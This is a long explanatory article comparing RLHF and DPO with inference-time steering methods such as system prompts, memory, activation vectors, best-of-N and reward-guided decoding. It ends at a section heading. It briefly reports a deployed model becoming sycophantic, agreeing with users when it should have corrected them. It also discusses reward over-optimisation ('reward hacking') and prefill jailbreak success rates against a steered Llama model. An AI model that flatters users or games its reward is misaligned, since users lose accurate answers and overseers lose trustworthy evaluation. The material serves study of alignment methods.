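# Steering deployed language models without changing their weights: inference-time methods and stored preferences compared with RLHF

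## What does it mean to steer a model without changing its weights?

Steering a language model means moving its answers in a chosen direction, such as towards brevity or a more formal tone. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model further on people's judgements of its answers. RLHF, the technique behind the success of ChatGPT, stores the preference in the model's weights. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene each time the model produces an answer. Developers use them because they are quick to apply, because one model often has to serve people who want different things, and sometimes because the model's owner doesn't let outsiders retrain it.

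### What a language model computes

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens: words, fragments of words or single characters. For whatever text it has so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, writes as

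$$P_\theta(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that normally stay fixed after deployment. A large model has billions of them. Inference is running the trained model to produce an answer. The context is the tokens that come before the next one.

In a chat product, the software puts the whole conversation into the context as one sequence of tokens, with special markers to show where each speaker begins. The sequence usually starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that the user usually does not see. The messages from both sides follow, and then a marker that opens the assistant's next turn, where the model starts writing. Nothing from one chat reaches the next unless a program copies it into the new context.

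A model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ in the context $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Training changes $\theta$. Steering without changing the weights covers all the methods that leave $\theta$ fixed. A system prompt, or a stored note about the user, changes $x$. Other methods leave $x$ alone too, and either alter the intermediate numbers that the model computes on its way to the next token or have the model write several answers and keep only one.

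### RLHF in three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that later accounts treat as standard. The OpenAI team started with GPT-3, which had been trained only to continue text, and called the result InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts so that it would answer questions at all, then brought in preferences in three further steps.

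The first step was to collect comparisons. The model writes several answers to the same prompt and a person ranks them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), points out that ranking is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. Qualities such as tone or politeness also have no single correct version to write down. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for its labelling, and the rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

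Next, the comparisons become a reward model, a model that gives any answer a score. It is usually a language model itself, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects scores to choices:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

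The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $r$ is the score. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and about 0.9 when $y_1$ leads by 2.2 points. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ over all the recorded pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The formula also assumes that all raters share one $r$, but people differ, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring this can bias the scores.

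A single comparison carries very little information. Liu and colleagues reproduce a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. Asked who the South African president was, one model replied only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that officeholders change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more up to date and far longer, but the label does not record which of these differences led to the choice.

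The last step trains the language model itself to write answers that score well. If the score were the only aim, training could end up exploiting whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore charges for distance from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

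In this expression $\pi$ is the model in training, $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, the model as it stood before this step. The developer sets the price $\beta$. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution over outputs has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as $P$ assigns more probability to answers that were unlikely under $Q$.

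An invented example may help here. Suppose that a question has only two possible answers, a brief one and a long one, that the reference model gives each of them half the time, and that raters prefer the brief one nine times in ten. Bradley-Terry then puts the brief answer $\ln 9\approx 2.2$ points ahead. The objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

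where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta=1$ the ideal trained model gives the brief answer 90% of the time, 0.37 nats from where it began. With $\beta=2$ the figure is 75%, at 0.13 nats, and with $\beta=0.5$ it is almost 99%, at 0.63 nats. The raters' opinions are the same in all three cases. How hard the model leans on them is the developer's decision. (Real training only approximates this solution, and real answers number rather more than two.)

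Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution to express the reward through the ratio of $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. $Z(x)$ cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the weights directly on the comparisons, raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with the reference model as the baseline for both.

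RLHF had a large effect on GPT-3. Labellers preferred the biggest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally big GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and people who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues say the model was trained on the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers. Everyone who uses the weights gets that group's preferences. Lambert notes that by 2026 RLHF is only one part of what developers do to a model after its initial training, alongside instruction training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

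### "Answer briefly" in five places

Take one modest preference, "answer briefly", and consider where a developer, an operator or a user could put it.

To train a model to be brief through RLHF, a developer needs comparisons in which brief answers win. Lambert explains that average users often prefer longer answers, which can seem more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly, so RLHF tends to make models wordier. This affects even users who want two-sentence answers. The developer can collect new comparisons or penalise length, but either requires another training run, and the resulting model would also give shorter answers to people who prefer long ones.

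A scorer can apply the same preference later, to answers that the model has already written. In the simplest method, best-of-N, the software samples N answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Other methods score partial answers and use the scores to guide the next token. To favor brevity, one could subtract points for every extra hundred words, and change the penalty an hour later, without changing the language model. However, the scorer is usually a trained model that depends on its own raters' judgments, and an off-the-shelf scorer that overrates length would favor longer answers. Lambert reports that picking among parallel answers with a scoring model had not become common in openly documented recipes for reasoning models by 2026, although Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mentioned it when announcing Claude 4.

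The preference can also take the form of a vector. Between context and next token, the model's layers compute long lists of numbers, its internal activity. Activation steering changes those numbers during inference, usually by adding a vector. Lambert describes a recipe that researchers have used for traits such as flattery, and it would carry over to brevity roughly as follows. Run the model on many questions, once under prompts that call for terse answers and once under prompts that call for long ones. Average the activity at one layer over each set of answers and subtract the second average from the first, which gives a vector $\mathbf{v}$. Then, at every token of a new answer, replace the activity $\mathbf{h}$ at that layer with

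$$\mathbf{h}+\alpha\mathbf{v}.$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the answers terser and a negative one wordier. The vector has only 4,096 numbers for a Llama model with 7 billion weights, going by the dimensions that Liu and colleagues list.

The most obvious place to put an instruction such as "answer briefly" is the system prompt. Anthropic tried this in April 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, a wordy model, in its programming tool Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company worked on the wordiness through training, prompting and product design together. One new line in the system prompt limited the text between the model's actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no harm. After users complained about quality, engineers removed lines of the prompt one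 at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after shipping it. The instruction was about length, but it apparently also made the model somewhat worse at programming. The best evidence for this is the line-by-line removal, though it concerns a single evaluation. The users' complaints are weak evidence, because two unrelated changes had also degraded the product that spring.

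Finally, the preference can belong to one person. An assistant with a preference memory keeps a record such as "prefers short answers" outside the weights and uses it in later conversations. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's behaviour as depending on $p_u$, a representation of the preferences of user $u$, as well as on the situation and the model's internal state. The user may have stated these preferences, or software may have inferred them, possibly wrongly, from the user's behaviour. The survey also lists preferences stored as embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a preference) and as reward vectors, which weight different qualities of an answer. A preference stored as a sentence reaches the model through the context, as a system prompt does.

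| Where the preference lives | What is stored | Who can change it | Whom a change affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, through RLHF | The weights, with the preference spread across them | The developer, or anyone able to train a copy if the weights are public | Every user of that version | Restore an earlier version or train again |
| Scorer | A reward model and a rule for using it | Whoever runs the generation software | Everyone whose answers pass through the scorer | Change the rule or switch the scorer off |
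| Vector | A list of numbers, a layer and a strength $\alpha$ | Whoever runs the model with access to its internal activity | Everyone whose requests receive the vector | Stop adding it |
| System prompt | Text | The operator | Everyone who uses that product | Edit or delete the text |
| Memory record | Text or numbers about one user | The user, the operator, or software that writes memories automatically | That user, in later conversations | Edit or delete the record and anything derived from it |

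Much of the "who can change it" column depends on access to the model. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether they act before, during or after the model produces its tokens. Methods that act before, mainly prompts, work on closed models that outsiders can reach only by sending text. Methods that act during generation often require access to the model's internals. A customer of a closed model can write "answer briefly" in a prompt, or request five answers and keep the shortest, but cannot add a vector unless the provider offers that as a service.

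The last column also needs a qualification. Deleting a line of text takes effect at the next request, but if a conversation is already under way, its context still includes the answers the model wrote under the old rule.

### Layers of one system

Products usually combine several of the methods in the table. The model behind a chat assistant has typically already been through RLHF; the operator then adds a system prompt, and a memory feature may add a few lines about the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure in one such product. An update to GPT-4o, finished on 25 April 2025, added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other changes. The new model was markedly sycophantic: it agreed with users when it should have corrected them, qualified its answer or pushed back. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes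 that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause this. It had also seen user memory make the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI could change the system prompt faster than the weights. Late on Sunday night, staff edited the prompt, which OpenAI says was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, though it gives no figures for how well this worked. On Monday they began restoring the previous weights, which took around 24 hours. Training a corrected model would have taken longer, but OpenAI already had a good earlier version to restore.

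The layers also depend on one another. A system prompt works well largely because earlier training taught the model to follow instructions. Lambert gives the example of a model without that training, which might respond to "What is the capital of France?" by listing more questions about capitals. There is little reason to expect such a model to obey a request for brevity. But Pan and colleagues cite a result in which three worked examples and one system prompt made untuned models perform comparably to fine-tuned ones, and they take this as support for the view that alignment training is fairly superficial. Lambert accepts that a few examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat tests, but rejects that view because the gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. The two positions probably differ little on a preference like brevity, which is mostly style.

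Comparisons between RLHF and the other methods often involve different reference models. InstructGPT's reference model had been fine-tuned only on example answers, while the reference model for a system prompt or steering vector in a current product has usually been through RLHF. Half a nat of KL divergence is therefore measured from a different starting model in each case. Most such comparisons measure the effect of adding another method to a model that RLHF has already shaped.

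## How can a reward model steer answers as they are generated?

The RLHF objective has a known solution, so in principle a program could skip the training and sample answers directly from that solution, using only the reference model and the reward model. Exact sampling is infeasible, so best-of-N and related methods approximate it in different ways.

### The tilted distribution

Written with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$, the solution given earlier is

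$$\pi^*_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z_\lambda(x)},\qquad Z_\lambda(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}.$$

Researchers call this the tilted distribution because it shifts the reference model's probability towards answers with high rewards. A larger $\lambda$ means a stronger tilt.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With $\lambda=1$ the weights are 0.6, $0.3e\approx0.82$ and $0.1e^2\approx0.74$. Dividing by their sum, about 2.15, gives tilted probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The tilt raises C's probability from one in ten to about one in three. A remains fairly common despite its low score because its probability under the reference model was so high.

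$Z$ had three terms here. For a real model it has one for every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{45}$ ways to write just ten tokens. Working one token at a time doesn't avoid the problem. As Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out, even a single token drawn correctly from the tilted distribution requires a sum over every possible continuation. The exact probability of the next token $v$ after a partial answer $y_{<t}$ is

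$$\pi^*_\lambda(v\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\;\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{\lambda r(x,y)}\,\big|\,y_{<t},v\big].$$

The language model already computes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The expectation is a forecast of how well the finished answer will score, averaged over all the ways the reference model might finish it. A program has to estimate this expectation if it intervenes at every token, but not if it waits for finished answers.

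### Choosing among finished answers

The simplest method is best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N independent samples from the reference model. With N = 2 in the example, it returns A only if both samples are A, which has probability 0.36. It returns C if at least one sample is C, which has probability $1-0.9^2=0.19$, and B with the remaining probability of 0.45. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues give the general rule in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). If $F(y)$ is the probability that one sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower, then best-of-N returns $y$ with probability $F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N$.

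This formula uses only the order of the scores. If C's reward were 20 instead of 2, the tilted distribution would give C almost always, while best-of-2 would still give it 19% of the time. Best-of-N also cannot multiply any answer's probability by more than N. If one in a thousand of the reference model's answers is good, 16 samples will include a good one less than 2% of the time. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) treat this as a basic limit of search. They tested Llama 3.1 8B with attacks that write the opening of a harmful reply for the model to continue. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time against the plain model and still 34% of the time against best-of-64.

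Soft best-of-N also scores N samples, but it returns one at random, choosing each with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the output distribution converges to the tilted distribution as N grows, and that a stronger tilt needs more samples. (The paper's $\lambda$ is a temperature, the inverse of the $\lambda$ used here.) In the paper's comparison, plain best-of-N falls noticeably short of the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence until N is about 50. The soft version stays close to that trade-off for every N, as long as the tilt is mild enough.

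That leaves two settings to choose, N and $\lambda$. Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which has one. The program draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. If the reference model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the returned answer's score $s$ has the density

$$q_\mu(s)=(\mu s+1)\,e^{\mu(s-1)},$$

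and its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward. An operator could therefore move between mild and strong steering by changing $\mu$, where RLHF would require a newly trained model for each $\lambda$. The even spread is a milder assumption than it looks, since a program can convert any scores into percentile ranks. But the method then approximates a tilt by rank, and a huge gap between the best answer and the second best counts for no more than a small one.

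| Method | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tilted, λ = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Soft best-of-2, λ = 1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 1 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 1.62 |

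In this example, best-of-2 is only slightly less efficient than tilting. A tilt with $\lambda\approx0.62$ would reach the same average reward of 0.83 with a KL divergence of 0.107 nats, compared with 0.121 for best-of-2.

### How far best-of-N can move a model

For years papers gave the KL divergence of best-of-N as exactly $\ln N-(N-1)/N$. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound:

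$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(N)}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\;\le\;\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For N = 16 the bound is about 1.84 nats, and the divergence in the three-answer example is 1.62. That divergence cannot exceed $\ln 10\approx2.30$, its value when C appears every time, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula's error is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely answer. For a paragraph of free text, $\delta$ is tiny and the formula is accurate at ordinary values of N, but for a yes-or-no question the formula can give a value that is far too high.

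For large N the bound is roughly $\ln N-1$, so each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. A thousand samples give at most 5.9 nats. Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-N beats a plain sample at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, which is 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16, so most of the possible gain comes from the first few samples. These win rates are based on the reward model's own scores, and the search also favors answers that the model scores too highly.

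### Scoring an answer before it is finished

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, bring the reward model into every token. ARGS stands for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, and each step goes as follows:

1. Take the $k$ tokens that the language model considers most likely to come next.
2. Append each of them to the text so far and have the reward model score the result.
3. For each candidate, add $w$ times the reward to the language model's log-probability.
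4. Keep the token with the highest total, or draw one at random with probabilities that rise with the total.

With $k=10$ and $w=1.5$, ARGS raised the average reward of a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model by about 20% over always taking the most likely token. GPT-4 rated the ARGS answer better or tied in 64% of comparisons. These ratings are better evidence than the average reward, because the reward was computed by the same reward model that steered the answers.

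When Khanov and colleagues raised $w$ further, the average reward fell, even though ARGS is designed to raise it. Over-optimisation is different, because the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality drops. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours short-term reward, which would mean that the scores of partial answers were poor predictors of the final score.

These forecasts are likely to be poor because reward models normally learn only from people's comparisons of complete answers. Rashid (2026) proves in a doctoral thesis, *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, that such training does not determine the scores of partial answers. A reward model could give every unfinished text a score of zero, assign the full score at the last token, and still fit the training data perfectly. ARGS would then guide only the choice of the last token.

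Rashid also ran a small check on pairs of human-written summaries, some whole and some cut to a quarter, half or three quarters of their length. Two people judged which summary in each pair looked more promising. An ordinary reward model agreed with them on 80% of the whole pairs and only 43% to 50% of the cut ones. There were ten pairs at each length, and ties were excluded, so the individual percentages mean little, but the drop is consistent with the proof. Real reward models probably do better than the worst case, since ARGS improved answers and *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) reports a positive correlation between the scores of partial and complete answers.

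The usual remedy is to train a scorer for partial answers, which requires deciding what the score should mean. PARGS, Rashid's variant of ARGS, trains the reward model on openings of every length and gives each opening the label of the answer it came from. This relies on the shaky assumption that a winning answer also has the better opening. When Rashid had the language model write new endings for the openings of losing summaries, the original winner outscored them in only about 60% of cases. Rashid later showed that the learned score depends on how often an opening happens to lead to winners in the dataset, so an opening shared by one excellent answer and two poor ones can score below the opening of a mediocre answer.

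The scorer in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) instead predicts the average reward that the reference model would get if it finished the answer from that point. Its training data are endings written by that model, so a new language model calls for a new scorer. Rashid's second method, FaRMA (Faster Reward Model for Alignment), aims for the best reward still reachable. Its training alternates between ordinary comparisons of full answers and a consistency rule, under which the value of a partial answer should equal the highest value among its one-token extensions:

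$$V(y_{1:t}\mid x)=\max_{v}V(y_{1:t},v\mid x).$$

The choice of what the scorer predicts matters even with three answers. Suppose A and C begin with "Yes" and B with "No", and the reference model starts with "Yes" 70% of the time. Under the tilted distribution with $\lambda=1$, "Yes" should come first 62% of the time. A scorer that predicts average reward gives "Yes" a value of 0.29 and "No" a value of 1, which produces "Yes" 53% of the time. A scorer that predicts the best reachable reward gives them values of 2 and 1, which produces "Yes" 86% of the time. The correct forecast always lies between the average and the maximum, because it gives rare good endings more weight than their probability but still accounts for how rare they are.

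Rashid criticises controlled decoding for depending on the reference model. In the thesis's example, one opening leads to rewards of 6 and −6 equally often, so its average is zero. Controlled decoding therefore prefers an opening that always leads to 4, even though the first can lead to the best answer. The objection holds if the aim is to find the highest-scoring answer, but if the aim is to imitate RLHF, the forecast should depend on the reference model, as it does in the exact formula for the next token.

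Experiments have not settled which scorer is best. On summaries of Reddit posts, Rashid measured an average reward of 2.36 for PARGS and 0.32 for controlled decoding. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, ranked controlled decoding above PARGS on prompts that test helpfulness and harmlessness, and they regard expected future reward as the sounder target. The two groups used different models and variants of controlled decoding, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

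### Guidance learned directly from preferences

Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, drop the separate reward model. They train a small guidance model to estimate $p$, the probability that an answer continuing with a given token will beat a fixed rival. The rival is the ending that the reference model writes when it always takes its most likely token. The next-token rule is approximately

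$$\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, a token whose continuations win three times in four gets three times its former weight, and a token that breaks even keeps the weight it had. (The weights still have to be rescaled to add up to one.)

In PITA's training loop, the guided model writes part of an answer and stops at a random point. The reference model then finishes the text twice, once by sampling at random and once by taking its most likely tokens. A preference judgement between the two endings becomes a training example for the guidance model, and the loop repeats with the updated model. On mathematics and sentiment tasks, PITA performed about as well as a method that had the true reward, and better than one that first had to learn a reward model from preferences. The guidance model still serves the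 same purpose as a reward model, and it depends just as much on whoever supplied the judgements.

### Searching block by block

A program can also steer generation in blocks of a fixed number of tokens. It samples several candidates for the next block, scores the answer so far with each candidate attached, keeps the best and continues from there. A beam-search version keeps several partial answers and prunes them after every block. The scorer still has to score unfinished text, but it does so much less often than in ARGS and has more text to score each time.

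Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise selection generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with about a tenth of the samples that selection among whole answers needs. The KL divergence from each block's selection adds up, so an answer of ten blocks with four candidates each allows up to 6.4 nats, while best-of-4 on whole answers allows at most 0.64 nats for the same number of generated tokens.

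Quamar and colleagues argue that most of the sampling should go to the early blocks, because a bad opening is hard to recover from. In their example, a pep talk for a discouraged teenager, an even schedule samples three candidates for each of four blocks. A front-loaded schedule samples the same total of twelve, but splits them six, three, two and one. The extra candidates at the start included a warmer opening, which led to a better reply.

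Across eight models, the front-loaded schedule beat the even one, which beat a schedule that spent most on the final blocks. The front-loaded schedule also usually beat best-of-30 with the same amount of computation. On school mathematics problems with Mistral 7B, it won 77% of comparisons with the unsteered model, against 54% for best-of-30. For Llama 2 7B on harmlessness, the figures were 79% and 75%. For Pythia 6.9B on mathematics, it did slightly worse than best-of-30. Quamar and colleagues concede that other tasks may need other schedules, such as writing a story with a late twist or a program whose last line matters most.

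All of these searches choose among candidates generated by the reference model. Lin and Zhang's method, GGRO, aims to widen that set. It measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. When uncertainty passes a threshold, GGRO chooses and inserts a token using the reward model's gradients, which indicate how the score would respond to a change of token. The language model then continues to the next uncertain point. After several attempts at the segment, GGRO keeps the one with the highest score.

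### Combining rewards and limits

The simplest way to combine several rewards is a weighted sum, such as helpfulness minus the length penalty mentioned earlier. Someone has to choose the weights, which can differ from one request to the next. The scale of each reward also matters, because multiplying one reward's scores by ten can change which answer best-of-N picks, though it makes no difference when that reward is used alone.

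Chittepu and colleagues offer a way to choose one of them. Their method, LARA, uses a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harmfulness, and scores answers by

$$r(x,y)-\kappa\,c(x,y),$$

where $\kappa$ is the price of harm. (They write $\lambda$ for this price.) The operator sets a budget for average harm instead of guessing $\kappa$. LARA samples several answers to each prompt in a small calibration set, reweights them to imitate the tilted distribution, and estimates the average cost at a given price. If the cost is over budget the price goes up, and if it is under budget the price comes down. A higher price never raises the average cost under the tilted distribution, so a binary search finds the right value quickly.

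Suppose that answer C has a harm score of 1 and that A and B score 0. The tilted distribution with $\lambda=1$ gives C 34% of the time. If the operator tolerates 20%, subtracting a penalty of about 0.74 per unit of harm from the reward is enough to meet that limit.

The proof applies to the tilted distribution over whole answers, which best-of-N approximates. In tests with two 3-billion-parameter models, best-of-N exceeded the harm budget when the penalty on harm was below its calibrated value and stayed within the budget when it was above, but answers became less helpful as the penalty rose. Chittepu and colleagues call the calibrated penalty a heuristic for token-level methods. The budget limits only average harm, so rare but severe failures can still occur. The calibration prompts also have to resemble those that users will send.

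When GPT-4o-mini judged the best-of-N answers, however, its ratings hardly changed with the relative weight given to helpfulness and harmlessness. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for the two qualities had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for dedicated scoring models. That explanation is plausible, but part of the measured improvement may also be specific to the dedicated scorers.

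### Costs and access

| Method | Text generated | Scorer calls | When the user can start reading | Access needed to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, plain or soft | N answers | N | After all N are finished and scored | Finished text |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ + 1 answers on average | μ + 1 on average | After all are finished and scored | Finished text |
| Blockwise search, n candidates per block | n versions of each block | n per block | After the first block | Ability to continue a partial answer |
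| ARGS, PARGS, token-level controlled decoding | One answer | k per token | From the first token, but slowly | Next-token probabilities |
| FaRMA | One answer | One per token | From the first token | Next-token probabilities |
| PITA | One answer | Guidance model runs at every token | From the first token | Next-token probabilities |

Best-of-N can generate its N answers in parallel on enough hardware, so it need not take N times as long, but the user sees nothing until the slowest answer is finished. Token-level guidance generates a single answer but calls a scorer along the way, so the added computation depends on the scorer's size. Rashid estimates that, with ten candidates per token, the same small scorer adds 0.47 times the base computation for a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and 4.3 times for the much smaller GPT-2 Large. Best-of-10 adds nine times the base computation for either model.

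Rashid also timed several methods on 100 summaries, using a 1-billion-weight Llama model and scorers built from the same model. Without steering, the job took 2 minutes. ARGS took 32 minutes, PARGS 31 and controlled decoding 29, with around 600 scorer calls per summary. FaRMA took 5 minutes with 53 calls, because its scorer rates every token in the vocabulary in a single pass. CARDS, which works in segments, took 17 minutes. It needed 33 scorer calls per summary but about 305 calls to the language model.

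A model trained with DPO ran in 2 minutes, the same as the unsteered model, because the preference was already in its weights. Training it took 254 minutes, compared with 82 for FaRMA's scorer. If the hardware was comparable, FaRMA's total time, including training, would exceed DPO's after somewhat more than 5,000 summaries. Guidance therefore suits preferences that change often or apply to few requests, while training the model takes less total time for a fixed preference with heavy traffic.

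A customer's access to the models may determine which method they can use before cost becomes a factor. Best-of-N, soft best-of-N and best-of-Poisson work even on closed models, because they handle only finished text. Blockwise search works if the provider lets the customer submit a partial answer for the model to continue. ARGS considers only the top $k$ tokens, so an interface that reports their probabilities would be enough in principle, at one request per token. FaRMA's scorer must use the same vocabulary as the language model. GGRO needs the next-token probabilities to measure uncertainty and access to the reward model's internals to compute gradients.

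## Does reward-guided generation change outputs as much as RLHF, and does it fail the same way?

RLHF and reward-guided generation have the same target, the tilted distribution, and Khalaf and colleagues call best-of-Poisson an inference-time approximation to RLHF. If both methods used the same reference and reward models and came close to the target, a user could not tell which one had produced an answer. In practice, their output distributions end up at very different distances from the reference model's.

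### How far each method moves

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives recent figures for training, using Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons of dialogue answers. One DPO-trained version ended up 16.85 nats from its reference model. GPT-5.2, as judge, preferred its answers to the reference model's 84.9% of the time.

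By the bound given earlier, best-of-N would need at least 57 million samples per request to move that far. Matching the win rate would take far fewer samples. Six would be enough for 85.7% if the scorer ranked answers exactly as the judge does. With a real scorer it would take more than six, and with a poor one best-of-N would never reach that rate.

Most of those 17 nats therefore seem to come from changes that don't affect the judge's preference, such as different wording for an equally good answer. More distance can even lower the win rate. When He and colleagues trained the model for a further round on comparisons it had labelled itself, the distance rose to 61.63 nats and the win rate fell to 82.9%. RLHF and DPO can change outputs far more than selection can, but they do not improve the answers by the same margin.

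### Coverage

Selection can only return what the reference model writes. Researchers call the relevant property coverage: how much probability the reference model gives to the answers one wants. Suppose that it writes a good answer with probability at least $\gamma$ on every prompt. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, note that

$$N\ge\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

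samples then include at least one good answer with probability $1-\epsilon$ or more. For 95% certainty, 15 samples are enough if one answer in five is good. If one in a thousand is good it takes about 3,000, and the scorer still has to recognise the good one.

Training has a similar limit. The tilted distribution multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model writes during training. But gains from training accumulate. If a good answer starts at one in a thousand and each round of training doubles its odds, the model gives it about half the time after ten rounds. Best-of-N starts again from one in a thousand at every request. Training can also carry a useful habit, such as checking a calculation, from the prompts where it was rewarded to other prompts.

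*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates how many samples it would take to match the effect of further training in models that write code to draw a described picture. An early checkpoint would need between a million and a hundred million samples to match checkpoints at most about a thousand training steps later. For mathematics, the paper cites an earlier finding that 100 to 1,000 samples can offset the gains from reinforcement learning. The graphics estimate is extrapolated from fitted lines and assumes a selector that always picks the best sample. Both figures come from tasks with checkable scores. Good samples are probably easier to find for a preference such as brevity or politeness, since most reference models write brief and polite answers fairly often.

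Preference training can also reduce the range of answers that later selection depends on. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an answer is a number $y$ between 0 and 1. One reward, $1-y^2$, is highest at 0, and the other, $1-(1-y)^2$, is highest at 1. A model trained on the average of the two always answers 0.5, which earns 0.75 on each. Best-of-N cannot improve on this because every sample is the same. A model that spreads its answers evenly earns only 0.67 with a single sample, but best-of-2 raises that to 0.83 for whichever reward the user cares about. The even spread is the best possible starting point for two samples. An operator who plans to select for different users should therefore want a reference model with varied answers, and training on averaged preferences tends to remove that variety.

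### Results against tuned models

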